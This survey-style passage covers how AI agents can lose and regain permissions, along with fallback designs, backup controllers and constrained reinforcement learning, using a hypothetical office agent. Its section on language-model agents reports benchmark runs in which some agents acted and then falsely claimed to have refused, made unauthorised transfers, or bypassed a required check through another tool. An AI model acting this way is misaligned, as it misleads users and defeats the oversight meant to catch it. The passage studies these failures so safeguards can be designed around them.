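An agent that has lost permission to edit can't make the edits that would improve its record. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that can't show a record of passed tests because it isn't allowed to run tests. The agent in AGENTCAP's sandbox is even worse off, because its requests lower its score.

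Eide and Holt argue that permanent restrictions would give operators a reason to hide failures instead of correcting them. Letting restrictions expire is no better, because time passing is not evidence that the agent has improved. In the system of Jlassi and colleagues, for example, trust drifts back towards 0.5, covering half the distance every 30 days, so that old successes count for less. But the same formula would raise a score of 0.2 to 0.35 after 30 idle days. For permissions, the drift should only lower scores. Zhang and Zhang suggest something similar, with rights that lapse when the agent has not used them for a while.

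The restricted agent therefore needs a way to produce new evidence without doing much harm. The four main options support different conclusions.

The agent can practise on a test copy of the software, where its mistakes hurt nobody and the monitor can run hundreds of trials in a day. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, grants autonomy for each class of task based on a fixed set of tests, and withdraws it when replayed tests or real use show a decline. Eide and Holt want every confirmed failure to become a compulsory test. If the office agent passes, it can foresee the problems that people already know about. But a copy without outgoing mail would never have revealed the supplier's email, so a good result there doesn't show that the agent can forecast what the real software will do.

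An agent that has lost permission to make edits can keep forecasting while a person makes them. This tests its forecasts against the real software, including any hidden rules. If the person carries out the agent's own drafts, the results are almost as informative as edits by the agent itself. However, the person will reject drafts that look dangerous, so the remaining ones will be safer than the edits the agent would have made alone, and its record will look too good. Running the rejected drafts in a test copy of the software would reduce this bias.

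In a **supervised trial**, the agent acts, but a person approves each action first. This tests both the agent's forecasts and how it carries out edits. The weak point is the supervisor. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. When fifty or more prompts had come before the command, only about 5% refused. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline over a session is still worrying.

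Weber and Taneja point out that a low rate of corrections may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend planting occasional errors to find out which. Inattention matters less when a monitor detects misses from the software, because it also counts those the reviewer overlooks. The reviewer's approval then limits harm during the trial, and the monitor provides the evidence.

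Requiring a person to approve the return of permissions adds no evidence about the agent's forecasts, but that person can check things that a score doesn't cover, such as whether anyone has found and fixed the cause of the wrong forecasts. Weber and Taneja require a recorded authorisation for nearly every promotion, as well as good results. But they also require the agent's rate of corrections to be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that needed no corrections in either period could not be promoted.

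### A schedule for the office agent

The parts fit together into a complete schedule. Its thresholds are only illustrative, and nobody seems to have tested such a combination.

The owner first sets the agent's maximum permissions. The agent may read, draft and edit without approval, may send messages outside the firm only with approval, and may never delete. Each class of action has its own record. For edits, the monitor uses the earlier betting test, which compares a 2% forecast with a rival rate of 10%. Each miss multiplies the total by 5, and each clean edit multiplies it by about 0.918.

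| Stage | What the agent may do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Edit alone | The total passes 5 |
| Approval | Edit once a person approves | The total falls below 1 (normal work) or reaches 20 (drafts only) |
| Drafts only | Draft edits and forecast their effects, while a person makes them | The agent passes its tests in the copy, and a reversed betting test reaches 20 |
| Supervised trial | Edit once a person approves | Twenty edits without a miss, then a person's authorisation |

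The first miss comes at the sixth edit, when the order sheet emails a supplier. The sheet's effect contract lists this email, so the miss counts against the agent and the total rises to 3.3. The agent keeps its permission, and the monitor adds the case to the tests in the copy.

A second undeclared email at edit 15 raises the total to 8.3, so the agent now needs approval for its edits. A well-calibrated agent has up to a 20% chance of reaching this stage at some point. That seems acceptable because needing approval is a small burden, and Eide and Holt likewise recommend responses that impose little burden when alarms are unreliable. If the next 25 edits were clean, the total would fall below 1 and the agent could edit without approval again.

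Instead, a third undeclared email gets past the reviewer at edit 22. That brings the total to 25, so the monitor takes away the agent's permission to edit. It also suspends sending, because all three misses were messages to outsiders. The agent can still read and draft.

Someone then looks for the cause and finds that the agent didn't know sheets can have email rules. The owner adds this to the agent's instructions. In the test copy, the agent then has to correctly forecast the three emails and the effects of edits to other sheets with similar rules.

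Next, the agent drafts edits and forecasts their effects, and a person carries them out. The monitor now tests the hypothesis that the agent's miss rate is still 10% or more. Each clean edit multiplies the new total by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and each miss multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. The total reaches 20 after 36 clean edits in a row, or after 55 clean edits if there is also one miss. If the agent's true miss rate is now 2%, it will need about 60 edits on average. If the rate is still 10% or more, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

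In the supervised trial, the agent makes the edits itself. Twenty clean edits are weak evidence that its forecasts are reliable, since an agent with a 10% miss rate would get through twenty without a miss 12% of the time. But the trial can also expose faults in how the agent carries out an edit, such as changing the wrong line because lines in the file have shifted.

Finally, a person confirms that the cause is fixed and restores the permission to edit. The original total restarts at 1, and the three failed edits remain in the tests. Sending stays suspended until the agent has forecast well for messages that a person sends. The agent lost its permission to edit within 22 edits, and regaining it takes about 80 more, most of which a person has to make.

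## What should the agent do once an action is off limits?

In the schedule above, the office agent lost its permission to edit but kept drafting edits for a person to make. This fallback suits edits to a sheet fairly well. Other actions need different fallbacks, and a badly chosen one can do more damage than the action it replaces.

### Six fallbacks

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it does harm |
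|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Things stay acceptable if nobody acts | A deadline passes, or a process already under way continues |
| Stop and hand over | Someone competent takes over and learns how far the agent got | The agent stops halfway, or nobody notices that it stopped |
| Ask first | A person reads the request carefully and answers in time | The person approves everything, or answers too late |
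| Take a smaller or reversible action | Side effects shrink with the action | Each small action sets off the full side effect |
| Undo | The earlier state is on record, and nobody has relied on the new one | Undoing has side effects of its own |
| Switch to a backup controller | The backup works from the current situation | The switch comes too late, or the backup is weak |

Doing nothing can still lead to harm, even when it looks like the safest choice, because stopping doesn't cancel what the agent has already set in motion. This matters for Calibrated Collective Oversight, whose guarantee depends on a baseline action that never causes a loss. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) describes an example in SafeLife, a test world for AI agents. SafeLife is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours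 they have, and the agent must build patterns in marked places, ideally without disturbing the green patterns already there. In the example, the agent places one new cell beside a stable green pattern, which falls apart a few steps later even if the agent does nothing more.

SafeLife therefore measures side effects by simulating 1,000 further steps after the agent has finished and comparing them with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. The score is 0 if the green cells are undisturbed and 1 if the agent has destroyed them all. In the example, the score is 4/7.

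Undoing an action can also have side effects. The order sheet emails the supplier whenever a delivery date changes, so restoring the old date sends a second email that contradicts the first. If a colleague has edited the sheet in the meantime, restoring an earlier copy would also erase their edits.

Smaller actions help only if their side effects are smaller too. If a sheet sends an email for each row changed, changing one row instead of a hundred sends only one email. Moving a date by one day instead of ten doesn't help, because the sheet sends the same email either way.

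### Stopping halfway

Suppose the office agent has to move 40 units of stock from one warehouse sheet to another. It subtracts 40 from the first sheet and then adds 40 to the second. If a wrong forecast about the first edit sets off the trigger, and the monitor immediately removes the permission to edit, 40 units disappear from the records. The agent can't finish the transfer or reverse it, because both need the permission it has just lost.

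The monitor could avoid this by waiting until the transfer is complete. That is reasonable if the second edit is low-risk, but not if the rest of the task is more dangerous than the gap in the records. Another solution is to leave the agent a narrow permission to make one specified edit that completes or reverses the transfer. The best solution would be for the software to treat the two edits as a single transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

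Many tasks with an irreversible step have no such protection, so the order of the steps matters a great deal. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user with no flight. If they had checked for seats first, they could have stopped without doing any harm.

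### Backup controllers

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in machines that can't simply stop, such as aircraft. One approach is to switch between two controllers, the programs that decide what a machine does next. The experimental controller may be faster or more capable, but only the dedicated safety controller has to be trustworthy. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998.

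The design is sound only if the switch happens while the backup can still reach safety. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its emergency brake slows it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

If a monitor checks the car every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check, even without speeding up. The monitor must therefore brake whenever an obstacle is within 50 metres. If it detects an obstacle at 45 metres and does not brake, the car will be 35 metres away at the next check, and even a perfect brake will not prevent a crash.

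More generally, let R be the set of situations from which the backup can reach safety without causing harm on the way. The main controller may take an action only if every possible result is also in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A system that starts in R stays there, because the check blocks any action by the main controller that could take it out of R, and each step by the backup brings it closer to safety along a harmless path.

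Shielding applies a similar check to single actions. A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action and then lets the agent continue, whereas a backup controller may stay in charge for many steps. Both methods usually need a model of what each action can do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) compute a backup policy from a model that includes its own uncertainty.

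The self-restriction rule has difficulty meeting this requirement. The monitor restricts the agent because its forecasts have been wrong, so the monitor can't rely on them to decide whether the backup will still work. It needs another source of information, such as the effect contracts that Wei and Xiong propose for tools. The rule also reacts to past errors, while the check above requires a prediction. This is often tolerable for an office agent, since the monitor can usually remove a permission between tasks, but a moving robot offers fewer opportunities to do so.

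### How good the backup has to be

A weak backup can be worse than none. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk. A separate recovery controller took over whenever a robot left a safe region around its upright position. One robot, Walker2D, falls quickly and often. They trained it for 8 million steps with recovery controllers of different quality, and repeated each version 10 times.

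Controllers were rated on 200 situations in which a walking robot had just crossed the edge of the safe region. Without help, 88% to 97% ended in a fall within about 20 steps. The success rate is the share of situations in which the controller got the robot back to safety.

| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% success | 9,634 | 636 |
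| 72% success | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% success | 115,608 | 30 |

The best controller cut falls by a factor of 3.94 but also reduced the reward by a quarter. The other two controllers tripled the number of falls, although each prevented most of the falls in the 200 test situations. A rescued robot soon loses its balance again, and every rescue is another chance to fall. The robots with the two weaker controllers also never learned to walk, as their rewards show, so they kept needing rescue.

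The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a direct edit has a 10% chance of a miss, and the fallback needs three steps with a 4% chance each. For 100 orders, the expected number of misses is 10 with direct edits and 12 with the fallback, even though each fallback step is less likely to miss.

The number of falls also depended on when the recovery controller took over. Daneshmand and colleagues measured the robot's distance from upright on a scale where a fall happens at about 1. They let the safe region grow during training and tried three final sizes with the 97% controller. There were 9,634 falls when the controller ended up taking over at a distance of 0.25, 17,722 at 0.45, and 29,984 at 0.85. An older distance measure was even worse at detecting trouble. A robot collapsing straight down never got beyond about 0.55 on that scale, while the edge of the safe region moved further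 out. In the runs that used this measure, 61% of falls came in attempts where the recovery controller never took over.

No single success rate separates useful backups from harmful ones. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the backup, a recovery controller, succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, yet falls dropped from 37,600 to 866. In this version, the robot learned to imitate the controller, but only from rescues that had worked. Two other training methods used the same controller without the imitation and had about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than with no controller.

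These reductions don't count the falls that occurred while the recovery controllers were learning. When Daneshmand and colleagues included those falls, the improvement on Ant shrank from 43-fold to 2-fold. A firm that builds a new fallback by trial and error can expect failures during training to offset the benefit in a similar way, unless it can reuse the fallback for many agents.

An agent can also come to depend on its backup. Walker2D's average reward fell from 636 to 260 when the 97% controller was switched off after training. An agent that does well while a reviewer corrects its drafts may also do worse alone, which is a reason to return its permissions gradually.

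Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller from the situations where it will have to take over, before any training. This advice also suits office agents. The owner could interrupt the agent at many points in a test copy of the software, including the middle of a stock transfer, and count how often the fallback leaves the records in order.

### Conservative, balanced and brave

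Bolychev and colleagues studied how readily a system should switch between a trained policy, which performs well but offers no guarantees, and a fallback that reliably reaches a goal. Their wrapper combines the two. It uses the trained policy's own estimate of future reward and stores the best estimate so far.

If the current estimate beats the previous best by at least 0.01, the trained policy acts. Otherwise, a random draw decides. At step t, the trained policy still acts with probability

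p × 0.9999ᵗ

and the fallback acts the rest of the time. The value of p sets the mode: 0 is conservative, 0.5 is balanced and 0.95 is brave.

The wrapper is at least as likely to reach the goal as the fallback alone. The estimate has an upper limit, so it can improve by 0.01 only a finite number of times. The random draws also favour the trained policy only a finite number of times, because their probabilities shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. After some point, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in.

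This last step assumes a fallback that works from any starting point. That may be realistic for a pendulum, but an office agent has no such fallback once it has sent the wrong email. The basic guarantee covers only where the system ends up. Under stricter assumptions, a second theorem limits how far the system can stray on the way.

The researchers tested the wrapper on two balancing tasks, using trained policies from early, middle and late stages of training and running 30 trials in each case. The conservative mode always reached the goal and earned more reward than the fallback alone, but it earned less than the other modes once the trained policy was good. The balanced mode did poorly with the early policy and well with the later ones. The brave mode earned about as much as the trained policy at every stage, but it sometimes missed the goal with the early and middle policies.

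The guarantee can hold despite those misses because it may take a very long time to have any effect. In the balanced mode, the expected number of random draws that favour the trained policy is up to 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000. The tests lasted at most 1,000 steps, and at the end the trained policy still had a 45% chance of acting whenever its estimate failed to improve, or 86% in the brave mode. An owner should therefore ask how soon a guarantee takes effect, as well as whether there is one.

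For the self-restriction rule, it would make more sense to base trust on the agent's forecasting record than on the number of steps. The three modes still suggest a sensible policy, in which an agent that is new or has recently made wrong forecasts runs in the conservative mode and gets more freedom as its record improves.

### Falling back at low confidence

The closest early experiment on side effects is by Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh (2022), in *How Sure to Be Safe?* They gave existing agents in two test worlds, SafeLife and Vase World, a safety policy that takes over when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. They tried two measures of confidence. Adding the safety policy extended the Pareto frontier, the set of best available compromises between performance and safety, to include compromises that the agents couldn't reach on their own.

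Burden and colleagues also found that the size of side effects depends on the difficulty of the task. This supports a fallback missing from the table above, in which the agent would keep the permission for easy cases, such as sheets with no automatic rules, and lose it for hard ones.

A trigger that only checks whether the agent's confidence is above a threshold can't catch an agent that is confidently wrong. The monitor could raise the threshold after each wrong forecast, so that an agent with a poor record needs more confidence to act. Nobody seems to have tested this.

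The later paper *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes it risky to pursue reward. The paper proves that the agent's average reward eventually catches up with that of the best mentor, and that the agent's own pursuit of reward won't cause any event that can be described briefly unless a mentor has caused it first. If a mentor deletes a customer's records, then, the guarantee no longer rules out that the agent will do the same. The agent is theoretical for now, because nobody has found a version that a computer could run.

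### Whether language-model agents stop when they should

A robot's backup controller takes over whatever the robot's main policy does. With language-model agents, the fallback is often the same model, which is expected to stop, explain itself or ask. Liu and colleagues tested how well models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. Each pair has an ordinary task and a nearly identical one with a single problem that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as missing information, a broken tool or conflicting records.

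An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it completes the ordinary one and declines the one it should not do. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Both companies have since released newer models. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly and declined 59.1% of the others.

The runs in which an agent should have declined ended in four ways:

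- In 59.9%, the agent held back and said so.
- In 17.8%, it held back without clearly refusing or asking, so the user might not know that the task was unfinished.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

The last group is small but the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. It was larger for some models. On tasks that called for a change in the software, 10.1% of the runs that GPT-5.1 should have declined fell into this group, as did 8.6% of those for GPT-5.2. Both models also made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. An agent's statement that it has stopped is therefore poor evidence that it has, so the monitor should check the record of tool calls.

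When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information, so many of these agents had noticed the problem or could have. The models were also no more careful when more was at stake. They refused in 63.0% of runs on tasks that would change something and 62.0% on tasks that only asked for a report.

Some results are more encouraging for the self-restriction rule. An agent that has lost a permission is in much the same position as one that never had the necessary tool, and models handled missing tools better than any other problem, passing 67% of pairs on average. On the pairs where they could do the ordinary task, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined every time a tool was missing. When a tool failed mid-task, the average pass rate was about 56%. Gemini's rate of declining fell from 100% to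 60%, although GPT-5's rose from 86% to 100%. It is probably best to remove a permission between tasks and tell the agent plainly that it is gone, but owners should test this on the model they use.

An agent that loses a tool can also look for another way to do the same thing. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. If the office agent can't edit the order sheet, it might upload a new version of the file instead. The restriction therefore has to cover every tool that can make the same change.

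### Matching the fallback to the action

The right fallback depends mainly on how well someone can repair the result if the agent gets it wrong. The office agent's permission classes already differ in this way, and its owner could assign fallbacks in advance:

| Blocked action | What someone can repair | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a sheet without automatic rules | Everything, from an earlier version | Edit a copy, which a person can merge later |
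| Edit to a sheet that sends emails | The sheet, but not the emails | Draft the edit and ask |
| Message outside the firm | Nothing, except by sending a correction | Leave it in the outbox for a person to send |
| Deletion | Nothing, once the record is gone | Suggest moving the record to an archive |
| Second half of a transfer | The transfer, if someone acts soon | Complete or reverse it under a narrow permission, then stop |

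Whether an edit is reversible depends on the sheet, so the owner has to know about the email rule. The agent can't rely on its own forecasts to decide this once they have proved unreliable. If nobody knows what a sheet does, the agent should treat edits to it as irreversible. An action can also become irreversible over time. Someone can stop a message only while it is in the outbox, and an archive may delete old records after a month.

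Reversible mistakes can still add up. Burden and colleagues point out that an agent that avoids only irreversible effects might repeat reversible ones indefinitely. Correcting a hundred misplaced edits at five minutes each takes a full day's work. The monitor should keep counting misses while the agent uses a fallback, and restrict the fallback too if it performs badly.

Before it asks or gives up, the agent may be able to find out more. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives a procedure for agents that rely on an uncertain memory of earlier events. The agent tracks every situation its memory leaves plausible, and it may take an action only if that action is safe in all of them. If several actions qualify, it prefers those with high reward and mild side effects. If none does, it makes the most informative check available, such as reading a record, and then tries again. If no check would be informative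 enough, it defers, passes the decision on or declines. If its budget for checks runs out, it takes a conservative fallback.

The office agent could follow the same order. If the monitor has blocked an edit, the agent can still read the sheet's rules, find the one that emails the supplier and include it in its request for approval. The reviewer then has to decide whether the edit may email the supplier, which is harder to approve without thinking than a general request to edit the sheet. *Designing for Doubt*, as Liu and colleagues describe it, similarly gives three options for a blocked action: asking for clarification, running a limited check or handing over to someone else.

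Even a well-chosen fallback can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a delivery date has to change by five o'clock, and missing the deadline would cost €400. A direct edit has a 10% chance of sending an undeclared email that costs €20 to sort out, so its expected cost is €2. If the reviewer answers in time on 90% of days, asking first has an expected cost of €40, twenty times as much. The owner could put a second reviewer on call, or allow the agent to make up to a fixed number of urgent edits a day when nobody answers. That exception would be hard to justify for deletions, where a single mistake may cost far more than a missed deadline.

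## Can an agent learn which actions to give up?

Several of the fallbacks above work only if someone already knows which sheets send emails. The agent's forecasting errors may reveal this, because they probably cluster on linked records, where one change sets off others elsewhere. A system that learned this pattern could block the risky edits and allow the rest. Methods for learning such limits exist, but researchers developed most of them on simulated robots and vehicles, so their results are only a rough guide to office software.

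### Reward with a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards. Its standard model for tasks with a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A CMDP specifies the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward r and a cost c for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The goal is to find the policy that maximises

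E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

while keeping

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on cost.

The usual way to enforce the limit is to charge the agent for cost. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises λ while the expected cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under d. As with the conservatism parameter, a higher λ means more caution.

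Suppose the office agent again gets a reward of 0.9 for a direct edit and 0.5 for a draft. One edit in ten leads to a miss, drafts never do, and the owner accepts 0.05 misses per request. The best policy is to edit half the time, at random, for an average reward of 0.7. A penalty of λ per miss lowers the value of an edit to 0.9 − 0.1λ, which equals the value of a draft when λ = 4. The multiplier λ hovers around this value, because the agent always edits when λ is lower, which exceeds the limit and pushes λ up, and only writes drafts when λ is higher, which brings λ back down.

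All this assumes that someone can write down the cost of every action in every state. If a system has to learn the cost function, the agent stays within the learned limit, which may differ from the real one. Errors also tend to do more damage than their average size suggests, because a reward-maximising agent will favour actions whose cost the learned function underestimates.

### Learning limits from demonstrations

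An expert who passes up an easy reward probably has a reason. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to learn limits for complex simulated robots. Their classifier scores each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps:

- The agent learns to maximise reward under the current classifier, with a Lagrange multiplier.
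- The classifier raises its scores for what the expert did and lowers them for what the agent did.

Where the agent and the expert behave alike, the changes cancel out. Scores therefore fall mainly for profitable actions that the expert avoided.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points whenever it entered certain tiles. It stepped back and forth on one tile until it was given the learned limits, and then it matched the expert. Two simulated robots that had to stay out of a region behind their starting point also matched the expert when trained with this method.

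Anwar and colleagues then gave the learned limits to two different robots, one with two disabled legs. Only their method brought these robots up to the expert's level. Limits from two simpler methods led to no violations, but they blocked so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the limits, even though violations ended those robots' runs early. A system can therefore avoid all violations without having learned the right limit.

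This method requires the expert's reward to be known, but colleagues in an office pursue different goals, and nobody writes them down. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that inferring the rewards from behaviour can produce unsafe agents even when every demonstration is safe.

The example above shows why. The safe agent edits half the time. Any reward that explains this behavior must be equal for edits and drafts, since otherwise the agent would always choose the action with the higher reward. But then editing every time would earn just as much reward while causing twice the permitted number of misses.

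Adding a shared penalty to known rewards has a similar problem. A penalty of 0.4 per edit would explain why this agent edits only half the time. But if a more urgent task made an edit worth 0.8 more than a draft, the penalty would have to be 0.8 to keep the agent to the same limit. With a penalty of 0.4, the agent would edit every time.

### Why mixtures of safe behaviour are safe

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, avoids rewards altogether. It describes each demonstrated policy by averages, such as the number of edits per hundred requests, and permits any policy whose averages are a weighted mix of the demonstrated ones. If cost is a weighted sum of these averages, and policies A and B both keep within a limit d, then for any weight w between 0 and 1

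cost of the mix = w × cost(A) + (1 − w) × cost(B) ≤ d

The mix therefore stays within every limit of this kind that A and B both stay within, even though CoCoRL never identifies the limits.

| Behaviour per 100 requests | Edits to plain records | Edits to linked records | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague A | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Colleague B | 10 | 6 | 84 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 20 | 3 | 77 |
| New combination | 30 | 6 | 64 |

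If both colleagues work safely, the equal mix is also safe, but the new combination may not be. For example, if the firm tolerates at most 30 edits of any kind, A's 30 edits and B's 16 are within the limit, but the new combination makes 36. Lindner and colleagues prove that the permitted set is as large as it can safely be, because any policy outside it breaks some possible limit that all the demonstrators respect.

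CoCoRL would also reject an agent that writes 100 drafts, because both colleagues might be respecting a limit on reviewers' time. An owner who wants a drafts-only fallback has to include it in the demonstrations.

The main experiment used a driving simulator. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at a four-way junction, and then had to drive straight. It always drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. When the software couldn't find a policy inside the permitted set, the car stood still before the junction and received no reward. Policies based on inferred rewards mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Direct imitation became unsafe when the other drivers were more aggressive than those in the demonstrations, while CoCoRL stayed safe.

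The guarantee depends on safe demonstrations and on averaging the right quantities. If the software counts only total edits, it can't distinguish an agent that makes 16 edits to linked records from colleague B. This is the vocabulary problem that Klassen and colleagues described, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not solve it.

### Learning limits from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from pairs of runs, with labels for which run is better and whether each one is safe. A standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, converts estimated costs Ĉ into the chance that a person prefers run A to run B:

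P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)))

A model trained on comparisons ranks the runs correctly but can misjudge their costs. Suppose nine runs cost 1 each and one costs 50, for an average of 5.9. A model that gives the bad run a cost of 10 still ranks it last, but it estimates an average of 1.9. If the limit on the average is 5, the agent appears safe when it isn't. Li and colleagues argue that such rare, high-cost runs are typical, because one collision makes further collisions more likely.

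Their remedy is a dead zone between the safety limit, set at an estimated cost of 0, and a higher value, δ. Training pushes the estimates for unsafe runs above δ instead of just above 0, which raises the average estimate. A second change trains the model to spread its estimates out, which gives the agent clearer feedback.

The table shows three tasks in which a simulated robot has to avoid obstacles. The last two columns are for an agent that knows the true costs.

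| Task and cost limit | Standard model: cost | Reward | Li and colleagues: cost | Reward | True costs: cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| Push an object, 35 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 34.9 | 3.2 | 36.2 | 4.8 |
| Press a button, 40 | 50.8 | 9.0 | 37.5 | 8.7 | 38.3 | 9.0 |

The new method kept the average cost within the limit on all six robot tasks in the study, while the standard model exceeded it on five.

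Much of this success came from corrections during training. Li and colleagues label a small batch of the agent's new runs, compare the share that the model classifies as unsafe with the share that was unsafe, and adjust δ to close the gap. Without labels from new runs, the cost was 22.7 on the first task and 37.5 on the second, both above their limits. This correction is the closest precedent here for using wrong predictions, since it changes the learned limit when predictions don't match outcomes.

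The method assumes the labels contain no errors. That is optimistic for office work, where people can reasonably disagree about what a user has authorised.

### Learning limits from safe behaviour alone

Comparisons require examples of unsafe runs, which an owner may not want to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the unsafe examples in a simulation instead. Their method, CF-KKT, works in four steps:

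1. It learns from the demonstrations how each action changes the state.
2. It takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and simulates many random variations of the actions.
3. It compares the reward of each variation, including an estimate of future reward, with that of the original.
4. It labels variations that would have earned more as unsafe, and trains the constraint on them.

The labels are right if the expert's behaviour is the best possible within the limits and the simulation is exact. If a variation earned more without breaking a limit, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best safe way and done better overall, which contradicts the first assumption. CF-KKT also trains on the demonstrations themselves, using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that an optimal plan under a limit has to satisfy.

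Zhang and colleagues measured how well the learned forbidden areas matched the real ones in four simulated mazes. They divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, while an earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425 even though it also had data that could include violations.

On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT led to 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 violating steps per thousand to 2.8. Only the constraint was learned from safe behaviour alone, because the final controllers trained partly on the risky data after the constraint had filtered it.

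The assumption about experts is doubtful for an office agent. A colleague who copies figures by hand may not know a quicker way, and CF-KKT would classify the quicker way as breaking a rule. The simulation also has to be accurate for actions that nobody demonstrated. If the simulation omits the email to the supplier, the agent can't learn from it that an edit sends one.

### Exploring with a learned model

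Forecast errors matter most directly when an agent relies on a learned model to decide what it can safely try. Proofs in this field often assume a "calibrated model", which here means that the model's error bars always contain the truth. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, state the assumption as

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β × σ(s, a)

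where f is the true next state apart from random noise, μ is the predicted one, σ is the model's uncertainty and β is a safety factor. (Their version also includes the actions of an opponent.) With probability at least 1 − δ, this has to hold for every state, every action and every round of learning at once.

Suppose the model predicts that an edit will change 40 cells in other sheets, with σ = 5 and β = 2. If there is no noise, the assumption requires the true number to be between 30 and 50, so an edit that changes 70 cells proves it false. This assumption is much stricter than calibration in the sense used so far. An agent that forecasts a 2% chance of a miss and misses 2% of the time is well calibrated in that sense, but its lists of expected changes are incomplete 2% of the time.

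Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, use such a model to keep a robot safe while it learns. Their method, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but achieves little. It then learns a barrier certificate, a function h of the state with three properties:

- h is at least 0 in the starting state.
- h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- If h is at least 0 now and the robot follows the certified policy, h is at least 0 in every next state the model considers possible.

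If the error bars are right, the robot never reaches an unsafe state, because each step leads from one state with h ≥ 0 to another. To explore, it considers other actions but takes one only if all the predicted results keep h at or above 0. Otherwise, it follows the certified policy. The new data make the model more precise, so the method can certify more states. This is a learned version of the check for backup controllers described earlier.

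CRABS caused no violations on four pole-control tasks. Other methods, which learn what is unsafe by doing it, needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. However, these tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma don't offer a formal guarantee for the whole method. They approximate the error bars using the spread of predictions from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. They call reliable calibration under changed conditions an open question.

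Ganguly and colleagues study environments that react, such as drivers who may refuse to let a car merge. They use a large fixed penalty for unsafe policies because a single Lagrange multiplier doesn't work when the reaction that slows the car most may not be the one that makes a crash most likely. If the model is calibrated and not too hard to learn, and the system responds smoothly to small changes, the average violation per round shrinks towards zero. Safe rounds can't offset unsafe ones in this average, unlike in the earlier section's guarantees for λ.

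But the limit on violations contains a constant raised to the power of the number of steps in a round, because errors grow from one step to the next. If each step multiplied an error by 1.5, ten steps would multiply it by about 58.

| Method | What its guarantee needs | If the model's forecasts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic update of λ | A correct record of harm and a harmless fallback | The guarantee still holds |
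| CoCoRL | Safe demonstrations and the right averages | It holds as long as the agent's real averages stay in the permitted set |
| CF-KKT | Optimal demonstrations and an exact simulation | Some of the unsafe labels may be wrong |
| Barrier certificate | Error bars that always contain the truth | One surprise can take the agent out of the certified states |
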